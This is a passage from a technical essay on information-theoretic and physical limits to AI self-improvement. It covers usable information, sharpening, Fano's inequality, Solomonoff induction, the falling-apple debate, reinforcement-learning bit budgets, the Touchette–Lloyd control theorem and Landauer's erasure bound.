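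Chen and colleagues take the result to mean that internal revision can be recursive without being unbounded. That is true only if "unbounded" means leaving C(A). Lu gives the example of an agent that solves more and more cases of a problem and stores the answers in a table. The number of cases it can quickly answer grows without limit, but the agent never leaves C(A). Lu says the theorem places no quantitative limit on practical improvement. Human researchers have no known method for solving the halting problem either, so an intelligence explosion would not require one.

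In a result closer to practice, Lu also proves that a learner needs at least ten yes/no questions to distinguish among 1,024 candidate rules, even if it rewrites itself between questions. It can still ask better questions first. In his simulations, a learner that revised its own method of choosing questions adapted after the mix of tasks changed. However, a simple greedy method did slightly better and examined sample tasks 768 times per run, compared with 49,920 times for the self-revising learner.

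### Usable information

The main reply to these theorems is that they don't account for the computation needed to find an answer, which is what makes chess hard even for someone who knows all the rules.

Usable information, or V-information, takes this into account. Choose a set V of predictors that the learner could realistically run. Then find the lowest average score, in the sense of log₂(1/p), that any of them can achieve on some unknown Y, first without the evidence D and then with it. The usable information is the difference:

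I_V(D → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | D)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information, which processing cannot increase. With a smaller V, processing can increase the quantity by putting the evidence into a form that a predictor in V can use.

Chess endgame tables are a good example, because a computer can produce them from the rules alone. Take the ending in which White has a king and rook and Black has only a king. There are 64 × 63 × 62 ways to place the pieces, and either side may be to move, which makes about 500,000 positions, including some illegal ones. The computer first marks every position in which Black is in checkmate. It then works backwards:

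1. It marks each position with White to move in which at least one move leads to a position already marked as lost for Black.
2. It marks each position in which Black has legal moves but all of them lead to a White win.
3. It repeats both steps until a pass marks nothing new. The legal positions that remain are draws, such as those in which Black can take the rook.

In this ending, White can force mate from any winning position in at most 16 moves. The same method works for larger endings, and complete tables exist for all endings with up to seven pieces. Some wins in these tables take more than 500 moves.

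Suppose we show a strong player seven-piece positions, half of them wins and half draws. Before seeing a position, the player has one bit of uncertainty about the result. The rules and the position together determine it, so the mutual information between position and result is one bit. But if the player judges only 80% of the positions correctly, and is equally confident about each, about 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so only about 0.28 bits of the information are usable. For someone who can look up the result in the table, the full bit is usable.

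None of the theorems measures this gain. The table contains no information about the outside world beyond the rules, and its Kolmogorov complexity is low because a short program can generate it. Generating the table takes computation, however, and each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly 60, which is why nobody has a table for the full game.

The "epiplexity" of Finzi and colleagues measures how much structure a learner with limited time can find in data. Data can be described by a program that makes predictions within the time limit, plus the extra bits needed to specify the data given those predictions. Epiplexity is the length of the program in the description with the smallest total length, and the extra bits measure what still looks random to the learner. A long run of fair coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, since the best program just gives even odds each time.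 A table of chess endgame results, which a short program can compute, could have much more. A learner too slow to repeat the whole analysis might still find many partial rules in the table, such as ways a rook can confine a king to one side of the board. A limited learner can therefore have a lot to learn from data that a short program produced.

### Sharpening

A language model can make a similar gain from its own answers. Suppose it answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of 30 different wrong answers 2% of the time. In 100 attempts, the most common answer will almost certainly be the correct one. The developer can then train the model to give that answer straight away. This training uses no external information, but the model can now do in one attempt what used to take 100. Huang and colleagues named this kind of improvement "sharpening" in 2024.

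Training a model on its own most common answers can also make it worse. If it gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and its most common answer, which is wrong, 30% of the time, this training will make it give the wrong answer almost every time. The model may do better by checking its answers when checking is easier than answering. For example, it is easier to multiply factors together than to find them.

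Sharpening ends when further attempts no longer find anything better than the model's first answer. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 15-round training run that used majority answers as labels. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and later fell. The paper likens the late rounds to training the model on answers it was already confident about. The ceiling may be much higher in chess, where a stronger player can often find a still better move by searching again.

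### What the theorems leave open

The data-processing inequality firmly limits what a system can know about facts that could have been otherwise, such as the side effects of a drug, what customers want, or which openings a particular opponent prefers. Even the endgame table can be wrong if it lacks such a fact. Under tournament rules, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A table computed without that rule lists some wins that a tournament player cannot force, and no analysis of how the pieces move would reveal the problem.

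The theorems don't rule out improvement in any ability that consists of working out consequences faster or more reliably. Such abilities include proving theorems, playing games with known rules, writing programs to an exact specification, and making existing programs run faster. They also include part of the skill of learning from data. An isolated system can't find out an alloy's melting point, but it might work out which measurement would be most informative and how to learn more from the result. It could therefore become more sample-efficient before it receives any new data.

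Much AI research is also computation in this sense. The result of training a model on a stored dataset follows from the code, the data and the random numbers used, provided the hardware works properly. In Shannon's terms, a laboratory that already has all of these gains no information from running the experiment. In practice it may learn a great deal, because nobody could have predicted the result with less computation. The theorems do not limit how far a laboratory can get with such experiments, though the supply of computing power might. Such experiments cannot settle whether customers will find the finished model useful, because that also depends on the customers.

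## How much each observation can teach

When an answer depends on outside facts, such as what customers want or at what temperature an alloy melts, a learner has to make observations. Better reasoning can reduce how many it needs, but not below some minimum. That minimum is about ten for some questions and tens of thousands for others that look equally simple.

### The least evidence that will do

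Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some data D have come in:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the hypothesis's prior probability, its probability before we see the data. P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the average of P(D | H) over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. To compare two hypotheses, we multiply their prior odds by the ratio of their values of P(D | H). If the data is three times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, the odds in favour of the first triple. If the data is equally probable under both, the odds stay the same, however much data we have.

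An inequality due to the information theorist Robert Fano sets a minimum error rate. Suppose N hypotheses are equally likely and the learner's evidence carries I bits about which one is true. Once the learner has guessed, someone who knows the answer could reveal it with one bit for "right" or "wrong" and, after a wrong guess, at most log₂ N more bits to name the true hypothesis. The learner's remaining uncertainty, log₂ N − I, is therefore at most 1 + P(error) log₂ N. Rearranging gives

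P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ N

A learner choosing among 1,024 candidate rules needs at least 8.5 bits of information to keep its error rate to 5%. If the answers to its yes/no questions are randomly wrong one time in ten, each answer provides at most about 0.53 bits, so the learner must ask at least 17 questions, compared with 10 if the answers were reliable.

For only two hypotheses, Fano's bound is zero or less and tells us nothing, but telling two hypotheses apart can still take an enormous amount of data. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.50 or 0.51, and we want to be wrong at most 5% of the time in either case. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.51 by 1.02, and each tail multiplies them by 0.98. After n tosses, the expected numbers of heads differ by 0.01n, while chance variation has a standard deviation of about 0.5√n. The best rule is to count the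 heads and pick the bias whose expected number is nearer. For a 5% error rate, half the gap has to equal 1.645 standard deviations:

0.005n = 1.645 × 0.5√n, so n ≈ 27,000

The order of the tosses carries no information about the coin's bias, so no analysis can improve on counting heads. A superintelligence would therefore need as many tosses as a person who just counts heads. An observer who can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs only about 13,000 tosses on average, but no stopping rule does much better. Smaller differences take far more tosses to detect, about 2.7 million to tell a 0.50 probability of heads from 0.501.

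### Choosing what to observe

Someone who could examine the coin's shape and weight might need far fewer tosses. Choosing a more informative observation can reduce the amount of data needed much more than analysing a poor one more thoroughly.

Suppose an alloy melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 °C, and each test shows whether a sample melts at a given temperature. A learner that chooses its temperatures can start at 500 °C and halve the remaining range each time, so ten tests narrow the range to less than one degree. If the temperatures are random, the nearest test on each side of the melting point is typically about 1/n of the range away after n tests, so the same precision takes on the order of a thousand tests. By then, the learner can already predict the result of another random test unless it lands in the remaining gap, which has about a 0.2% chance of happening.

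How much a learner gains from choosing its tests depends on which tests are available. To find one faulty component among 1,000 by testing them one at a time, it needs about 500 tests on average, whatever order it chooses. If it can test many components together, it can halve the remaining candidates with each test and needs about ten. Halving takes time, though, because each test has to wait for the previous result. A laboratory searching 1,000 temperatures could instead try them all at once in 1,000 furnaces and finish in the time of a single test.

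### The ideal predictor

Solomonoff induction shows how little data a learner could need if computation were unlimited. It assigns a prior weight of 2^(−K(μ)) to every environment μ that a computer could simulate, where K(μ) is again the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average.

Call this average ξ. Since the true environment μ is one of the terms in the average, any sequence of observations x satisfies

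ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

Taking logarithms shows that ξ's total score, in the sense of log₂(1/p), is at most K(μ) bits worse than that of a predictor that knew the true environment from the start. This holds however long the sequence runs. For a sequence of 0s and 1s, it also limits the total squared error in the predicted probabilities:

Σ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ) ≈ 0.35 K(μ)

Here ξₜ and μₜ are the probabilities that the two predictors assign to a 1 at step t. If a 1,000-bit program determines the sequence, the ideal predictor will give the correct next symbol a probability below one half at most 1,000 times, because each such mistake adds at least one bit to its total loss, which cannot exceed 1,000 bits.

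No computer can carry out this method, since it would have to consider infinitely many programs. We also can't tell from the bound when the learner will make its mistakes. It could predict well for years and then make many mistakes when it first encounters a strong magnetic field. A learner can also predict well without having found the true laws. If two theories make the same predictions about everything it has seen, those observations don't change the odds between them.

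### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) suggests that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from a few frames of video. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a code, at one bit per second. The first message is 4,194,304 bits long and forms a picture. Another arrives every ten years, and people gradually work out much of the physics of the sender's universe. A story cannot show that this would work, since its author decides what the physicists discover, but Yudkowsky concludes from it that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

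Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit. A new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version. He objects that people assume this limit is low. The basic equations of physics fit on a page, while an uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, takes up about 7.4 million bits, more than the story's entire first message.

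But most of those bits concern the colour of the apple and the wall behind it. This point is a large part of the reply by titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, who reads the passage as saying that three frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable. He agrees that the first few frames would teach a great deal, perhaps including that solid objects exist in three dimensions. After that, returns diminish quickly, since frame 21 adds little to the first 20.

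Titotal's main objection is that too many theories fit the video. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground could pull on everything equally, or objects could speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen mass about 25 orders of magnitude larger than anything in the picture. Two apples falling side by side even look like evidence against Newton, because they don't visibly move towards each other. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, whereas titotal puts the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons. Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball and a specially built balance, sheltered from draughts, to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory. Finally, titotal reveals that the apple and the grass in his illustrations are computer graphics, made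 with software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple are even harder to tell apart. They differ by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over a one-metre fall, so a webcam that resolves a millimetre is about a million times too coarse. Even with a perfect camera, an agent could mistake the difference for a slightly different strength of gravity.

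Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate raising a hypothesis from confirming it. With enough computation, a system could list every theory up to a given length before it saw any apple, but to confirm one it would need data that rival theories predict differently. Yudkowsky mostly claims that a system could raise the right hypothesis, while titotal mostly disputes that it could confirm one. Titotal is clearly right about confirmation, and he even grants that an AI could think of masses attracting each other. A summary of the story in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes a more modest claim, that a system could infer principles on the order of Galileo's, such as constant acceleration, from one or two frames. This is still too strong if the frames show only positions, because any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so testing the idea takes a fourth frame.

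A list of hypotheses long enough to include general relativity would also include a vast number of false theories, and the apple gives little reason to single out Einstein's. Yudkowsky may be right that general relativity would come up as a hypothesis, but "under direct consideration" has to mean more than appearing on such a list. Still, having the right theory early is valuable because it shows what to measure. General relativity predicts that light grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice the Newtonian figure. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, and astronomers tested this prediction at a solar eclipse in 1919. A faster thinker might have had the theory sooner, but would still have needed an eclipse or another suitable measurement.

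### Benthall's argument about prediction

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses Bayes' rule to argue against an intelligence explosion. His target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who modelled the growth of intelligence I as

dI/dt = O / R

where O is the effort that goes into improving the system and R, its "recalcitrance", is how strongly it resists improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and R stays constant, growth is exponential. If R also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth settles down to a steady rate and there is no explosion.

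To find out how R might behave, Benthall considers a system that predicts by Bayes' rule. He lists four ways for it to improve:

- It can compute the update more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can compute faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with a better prior, but by definition the prior is whatever the system did not learn from data, so it has no intelligent way to choose a better one.
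- It can get better data, but for that it has to interact with its surroundings.

He concludes that the system would not get far by rewriting its own algorithms and would mainly need faster hardware and better data. People worried about AI should therefore pay more attention to who can collect and store data. He admits that the argument is not decisive.

The first two limits exist, but Benthall treats them as if they were nearby without estimating how far real systems are from them, which is the mistake Yudkowsky complains about. A program that plays Nim with large piles would run enormously faster on the same computer if it switched from searching every line of play to counting binary digits.

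Benthall's claim about priors is true by definition, but it leaves out what a learner can carry over from one problem to the next. Suppose a mint makes only coins that land heads either 90% or 10% of the time. A learner that has noticed this from earlier coins can identify a new coin's type from three tosses with about 97% accuracy. A learner that applies Laplace's rule to each coin separately would need many more tosses to estimate the bias well. If it has records of the earlier coins, it can match the first learner by reanalysing them. One could call this learning from data rather than improving the prior, but the system still improves by changing itself, without new observations.

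The fourth item matters most, but Benthall's table lists its recalcitrance as "unknown". He argues that growth would slow if data became harder to get as the system improved, but whether this happens depends on the system's surroundings, which he does not model. He also treats data and algorithms as separate, but in the melting-point example, a better algorithm for choosing tests reduces the observations needed from a thousand to ten. His argument shows that a system with no access to new data will eventually stop getting better at predicting the outside world, but not that this will happen soon.

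### Bits per attempt in reinforcement learning

We can apply the same accounting to how developers train language models. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a mathematics or programming task and the only reward is a pass or a fail. The information in such a result is at most its entropy, which is highest when a pass and a fail are equally likely:

| Pass rate | Most bits per attempt | Chance that eight attempts all get the same result |
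|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 12.5% | 0.54 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 99% |

The last column matters because a popular training method scores each attempt relative to others at the same task. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, they provide no training signal. At a 1% pass rate, most groups of eight fail entirely, so most of the computation is wasted.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, tried to keep a model's pass rate near 50% during training. When the model fails most of its attempts at a task, their method starts new attempts partway through a successful one, and when it passes most of them, partway through a failed one. On programming tasks, a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) reached roughly the ordinary method's best score 2.01 times as fast, and one with 32 billion did so 1.55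 times as fast. Most of the gain comes from making the pass-or-fail results less predictable, and a smaller part comes from not generating the replayed steps again. The comparison does not include repeated training runs, so it does not show how much the speed-up varies.

Even one full bit is little information for a long attempt. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that for most of pretraining, a model can learn about 3 bits from each token (a word or piece of a word). In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives its single bit, or over a million on the longest tasks. According to the essay, these bit counts are upper limits, rewards for partial success could raise them, and some bits are worth far more than others. It still predicts that reinforcement learning will produce deep skill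 in the trained tasks but less of the broad ability that came from pretraining.

Experiments confirm that training on right-or-wrong verdicts can work while storing very little information. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes a model that made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per verdict, these attempts provide at most 320,000 bits. Training only a small add-on with 3 million parameters, while the original model stayed frozen, worked as well as training the whole model. The paper also calculates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, learnt from 5.3 million attempts. At one bit each, everything the verdicts taught it would fit in about 660 kilobytes.

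Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. This raised a model's average score across six mathematics benchmarks from 40% to 50%, compared with 55% for training all 7.6 billion parameters. On school word problems, training the 13 parameters brought the model to 91% with reinforcement learning but only 83% when it learnt by copying worked solutions. The size of the gain on these problems is unclear, because the paper gives the model's starting score as 76% in one place and 88% in another. The researchers also note that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

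Reinforcement learning can improve a model a lot with very few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, suggests that this is possible because nearly every bit is about success at the task, whereas most of the bits in ordinary text are about something else. It says that large gains sometimes appear after only ten training steps. But the method works only when the model is already close to being able to do the task. It could not teach a model a language from scratch, because that takes far too many bits. The post calls this explanation speculative, but it fits the results of Morris and colleagues well.

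The number of bits an observation provides does not limit the size of the improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. The bit only identifies the perfect candidate, and producing that candidate takes computation or earlier data.

The one-bit limit comes from the reward, not the environment. A failing program may return an error message with hundreds of bits of information about what went wrong. The model can read this message during the attempt, but training on the pass-or-fail reward alone doesn't directly teach it to predict such messages. A method that also learnt from the messages could get more from each attempt without any new access to the environment.

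### How much data people and models need

*The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times as many as a person gets, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as many.

The comparison is rough, partly because a model learns about far more subjects than any person does. Comparing individual skills is fairer. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. The essay estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday experience.

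The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the largest models take up terabytes, so evolution cannot have pretrained us with a comparable store of learnt detail. According to the essay, it more likely found a good way to learn. The figure of 200 million tokens leaves out sight and other senses, which might raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions. This would narrow the gap considerably, but people who are blind or deaf from birth have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the extra data may not be essential.

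Could larger models close the gap? The Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of many training runs, predicts a model's average error at guessing the next token:

error = E + A / (parameters)^0.34 + B / (tokens)^0.28

E, A and B are constants. When a developer splits a computing budget optimally between model size and data, the middle term, which depends on model size, is about 0.82 times the last, which depends on data. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term, so the last could grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the error. That would cut the data needed by a factor of only about 8.5. The formula describes existing training methods, so it doesn't rule out the much more efficient learning algorithm that some people hope AI will invent.

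The gap shows that current models use far more data than learning requires. For common work this may not matter much, because a developer can collect the data once and run any number of copies of the model. It matters more when few examples exist, as with a disease that has only 200 known patients. A system that needs thousands of cases must learn more from each one or wait for more patients.

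## Optimisation as a physical process

A system that has learnt from 200 patients which treatment works best still has to get that treatment to the next patient. Changing the world takes sensors, motors, memory and energy, so it is limited by physics as well as by information theory. Several results describe how much an agent can change for each bit it observes, and how much energy the change requires.

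### Optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the AI safety researcher Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from many starting states towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. He calls the set of starting states the basin of attraction.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly moves the guess a small step in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². The first step takes the guess to 1.004. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, it still ends up at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The basin of guesses that lead to √2 doesn't include every number, although Flint writes that the initial guess can be any number. From −1 his program goes to −√2, and from 30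 it overshoots further with every step.

A team building a house passes the same test, because if someone removes a wall, the builders put it back. Billiard balls fail it, because a nudge to one moving ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite also fails, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A bottle cap fails too, because it keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back a spilled drop.

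Flint then considers a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. Adding a robot programmed to move the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. It also adds new ways to fail, since one flipped bit in the robot's memory might stop it working or make it push the ball uphill. The contents of that memory are part of the system's physical state, just like the position of the ball, so Flint analyses the agent and its environment as one system. In some cases the two can't be separated. A tree grows towards its full size and can sprout again from a stump, but it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised.

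On this view, an AI laboratory is an optimising system if it keeps producing better models despite failed training runs and departing staff. Its basin of attraction depends on electricity and working chips as well as good software.

However, the definition leaves out learning. A ball rolls to the bottom of whatever valley it is in, whereas an intelligent agent in Legg and Hutter's sense can reach its goals in environments it has never encountered. The agent's ability matters more for self-improvement, and a system can have an attractor without having that ability.

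Flint also has to account for the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of a sealed system never falls. In a sealed chamber, the builders, the robot and the tree would all eventually run out of power and decay. He suggests either assuming an outside power source or asking only what the system does up to some deadline. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* draws a stricter conclusion from the same law: an optimiser can reduce the entropy of only part of the world, and the entropy of the rest must rise by at least as much.

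### Agents smaller than their world

In their work on "embedded agency", Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant study agents made of the same material as the world they act on. Flint credits them with showing that it is hard to design an agent that improves its own thinking if the underlying theory assumes that thinking affects the world only through chosen actions. A real computer also gives off heat, takes time and can overwrite its own program.

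They also point out that an embedded agent is smaller than the world it has to model. A memory of n bits can be in 2ⁿ different states. The world contains that memory and everything else, so it has more possible states than the memory can tell apart. The agent therefore has to leave things out or rely on regularities that make a short description possible. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because it is an imaginary predictor outside the world it predicts.

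However, an agent may not need anything close to a complete model. Suppose a world has n states, and an agent can take any of m actions in each. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) assume complete ignorance about where each action leads. They prove that, under this assumption, a policy that is optimal for a single reward carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the world.

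The proof uses symmetry. Swapping the labels on the actions turns a world in which one policy is best into an equally likely world in which another is best. All mⁿ policies are therefore equally likely to be optimal, and learning which one is optimal provides n log₂ m bits of information. With 1,000 states and four actions, this is 2,000 bits, while a full description of the same world requires nearly four million probabilities.

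The result shows that an agent too small to model the whole world can still act perfectly in it, at least for one goal. An agent with many different goals would need to know more. The result is also about a finished policy, so it does not show how many observations or how much computation the agent needed to find it.

### Requisite variety

In the 1950s the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, described a limit that depends on what an agent can do. Under his law of requisite variety, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces.

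Suppose 12 different disturbances can hit a system and the regulator has three responses. Suppose also that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. However the regulator assigns its responses, at least four disturbances must get the same one, and those four lead to four different outcomes. In general,

log₂(outcomes) ≥ log₂(disturbances) − log₂(responses)

The regulator needs at least 12 responses to hold the outcome constant against all 12 disturbances. If it has only three, it cannot do this, however carefully it chooses among them.

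The assumption about different outcomes matters. A thick wall has only one "response", yet it protects a house against wind from any direction because it turns many disturbances into the same result. Where nothing in the surroundings does this, the regulator has to choose a response to suit the disturbance, so it also needs to know which disturbance has occurred.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

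Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much that knowledge can contribute. Let X be the state of a system before the controller acts, A the action and Y the state afterwards. The entropy that the controller removes is H(X) − H(Y), and their theorem is

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

B is the most entropy that any controller could remove without observing the state, from the most favourable initial distribution of states. I(X;A) is the mutual information between the state and the action. Feedback can therefore remove at most I(X;A) bits of entropy more than B.

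Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a proof that shows why. We can sort the occasions on which the controller acts by the action it takes. On those when it takes action a, it does exactly what a blind controller that always takes a would do, only starting from a narrower set of states. It therefore removes at most B bits. Averaged over all the actions, this gives

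H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B

Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). Subtracting from H(X) gives

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B = I(X;A) + B

The proof also shows why B has to cover every starting distribution. Observation narrows the states the controller faces, and a blind action may work much better on the narrowed set than on the original one.

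Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a hidden bit. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller wants it to be 0. It can flip the bit or leave it alone. Without a sensor, the bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the controller does, so B is zero. With a sensor, the controller flips the bit when the reading is 1. It then fails exactly when the sensor is wrong:

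| Sensor | Chance that the bit ends as 0 | Entropy left (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrong 25% of the time | 75% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Wrong 11% of the time | 89% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Never wrong | 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In every row, the entropy removed equals the mutual information between the bit and the action, which is the most the theorem allows. A cleverer controller could not remove more with the same reading, but one with more readings could. If three readings each have an independent 11% chance of being wrong, their majority is wrong 3.4% of the time, and acting on it removes 0.79 bits.

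If the controller has a third action that sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before, B becomes one bit and the controller needs no sensor. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs block a lot of sound without detecting any of it, while the headphones have to detect the incoming sound to produce the wave that cancels it.

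The guide also describes a game that shows how uneven the value of information can be. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random. The player enters a string, and the computer outputs 00000 if the two match and its own string if they don't. The player tries to minimise the output's entropy. A player who sees none of the computer's string can reduce it from 5 bits to 4.94, and one who sees two bits can reduce it to about 4.64. With four bits the figure is 2.83, and with all five it is zero.

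The fifth bit therefore removes 2.83 bits of entropy. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total entropy removed and does not limit each further observation to one bit. *Proof Explained*, the guide's sequel, calculates that B is one bit in this game, so the limit for a player who sees all five bits is six, more than the five there are to remove. The theorem also does not guarantee that an observation removes any entropy. A player who sees the whole string and enters its opposite uses five bits of information and removes no entropy.

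The theorem covers one observation followed by one action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports a similar result for the physical entropy of a system under repeated feedback.

A larger gap is that low entropy may have little to do with what anyone wants. An agent that always fails in the same way produces an outcome with no entropy. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026) gives the example of someone who has to go out and wants to be dressed for the weather. Staying at home always leads to the same outcome, so a blind policy can remove all the entropy. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a person who always takes an umbrella on the right days has looked outside.

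The essay proves a version of the theorem for goals. It measures how far the distribution of outcomes is from the one the agent wants, and shows that, up to a correction term, the agent needs information about the environment to get closer than a less informed policy could. The author had substantial help from language models with the proofs, so independent checking would be useful. The conclusion is plausible, since nobody can reliably dress for the weather without some evidence about it.

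### What one observed bit can unlock

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, asked a related question in *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock* (2023). He measured optimisation by how much someone could learn about a controller's goal from the outcome. For example, a controller that can bring about any one of eight outcomes on request has three bits of optimisation. He conjectured that a controller that observes n more bits gains at most n bits of optimisation.

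He soon found a counterexample, in which a machine copies a million-bit message from the controller into the world, but only if the controller also enters the right 50-bit password. A controller that has to guess succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ tries, so it achieves about a billionth of a bit of optimisation on average. If the controller has seen the password, it can choose among 2^1,000,000 outcomes, so 50 bits of observation allow a million bits of optimisation.

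If the password is one bit long, a guess is right half the time, so seeing the bit adds about half a million bits. A longer message would make the gain larger, with no fixed limit.

This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Suppose the right password lets a controller overwrite a million random bits with zeros. The theorem's baseline B covers every starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same. A blind controller that always guesses that password removes a million bits of entropy, so B is a million bits and the theorem allows a reduction of 1,000,050. The theorem therefore sets almost no limit when the surroundings contain something like a lock.

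Surroundings that give this kind of leverage are possible even under laws that, like those of physics at the smallest scale, don't destroy information. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023), by the blogger dr_s, shows this with a world made of a single string of bits and rules that can always be run backwards. The simplest lock in that world compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. It can be built from a standard reversible operation, in which case it takes three steps and uses up two "fuel" bits that must start out as 0 and 1. Other basic operations need more fuel or none.

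The controller also has to know the rules of this world. By dr_s's calculation, each swap takes four addresses to write down, given a suitable basic operation. In a world of about a billion bits, an address is 30 bits long, so a list of a million swaps would take 120 million bits. But if the environment is structured so that the swaps follow a regular pattern, the rule can be written as "do this for every position from here to there", which takes only about 140 bits. A controller that knows only some of the rules gradually loses control, as operations it doesn't know about scramble the bits it was relying on.

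A commenter objects that flipping a switch that opens many doors is still only a one-bit choice, and that most of the optimisation went into building the switch. This is true of a single switch, but in Wentworth's example each bit of the message controls its own switch. The more general point about earlier optimisation still holds, because someone or something had to produce the lock, the fuel and the controller's knowledge of the rules. Similarly, a stolen bank password is valuable only because other people have built banks.

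Early in the twentieth century, chemists at BASF tested thousands of substances to find a good catalyst for making ammonia, the basis of modern fertiliser. Picking one substance out of 4,096 takes only 12 bits of information, but that choice affects every tonne of ammonia made with the catalyst. A discovery that can be specified in a few bits can still take a long time to find.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

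In the hidden-bit example, a perfect sensor moves a bit of entropy into the controller's memory rather than destroying it. The memory held a known value before the measurement, and afterwards it records whether the bit was 0 or 1. To use the memory again, the controller has to erase that record.

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasure has a minimum cost. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least that much, so at temperature T they receive heat of at least

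E = kT ln 2

At room temperature (300 kelvin), this minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Operations that only rearrange states, such as flipping a bit, have no such minimum, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it. The same bound applies to a controller that sets the hidden bit to 0 without measuring it.

Present hardware uses far more energy than this limit requires. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip introduced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and can perform up to about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 150 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Each operation involves many internal steps, but even if it erased 1,000 bits, the chip would still use about 150,000 times the minimum. Engineers may never get close to Landauer's bound, but the bound itself allows AI hardware to become thousands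 of times more efficient.

### Energy, bandwidth and delay

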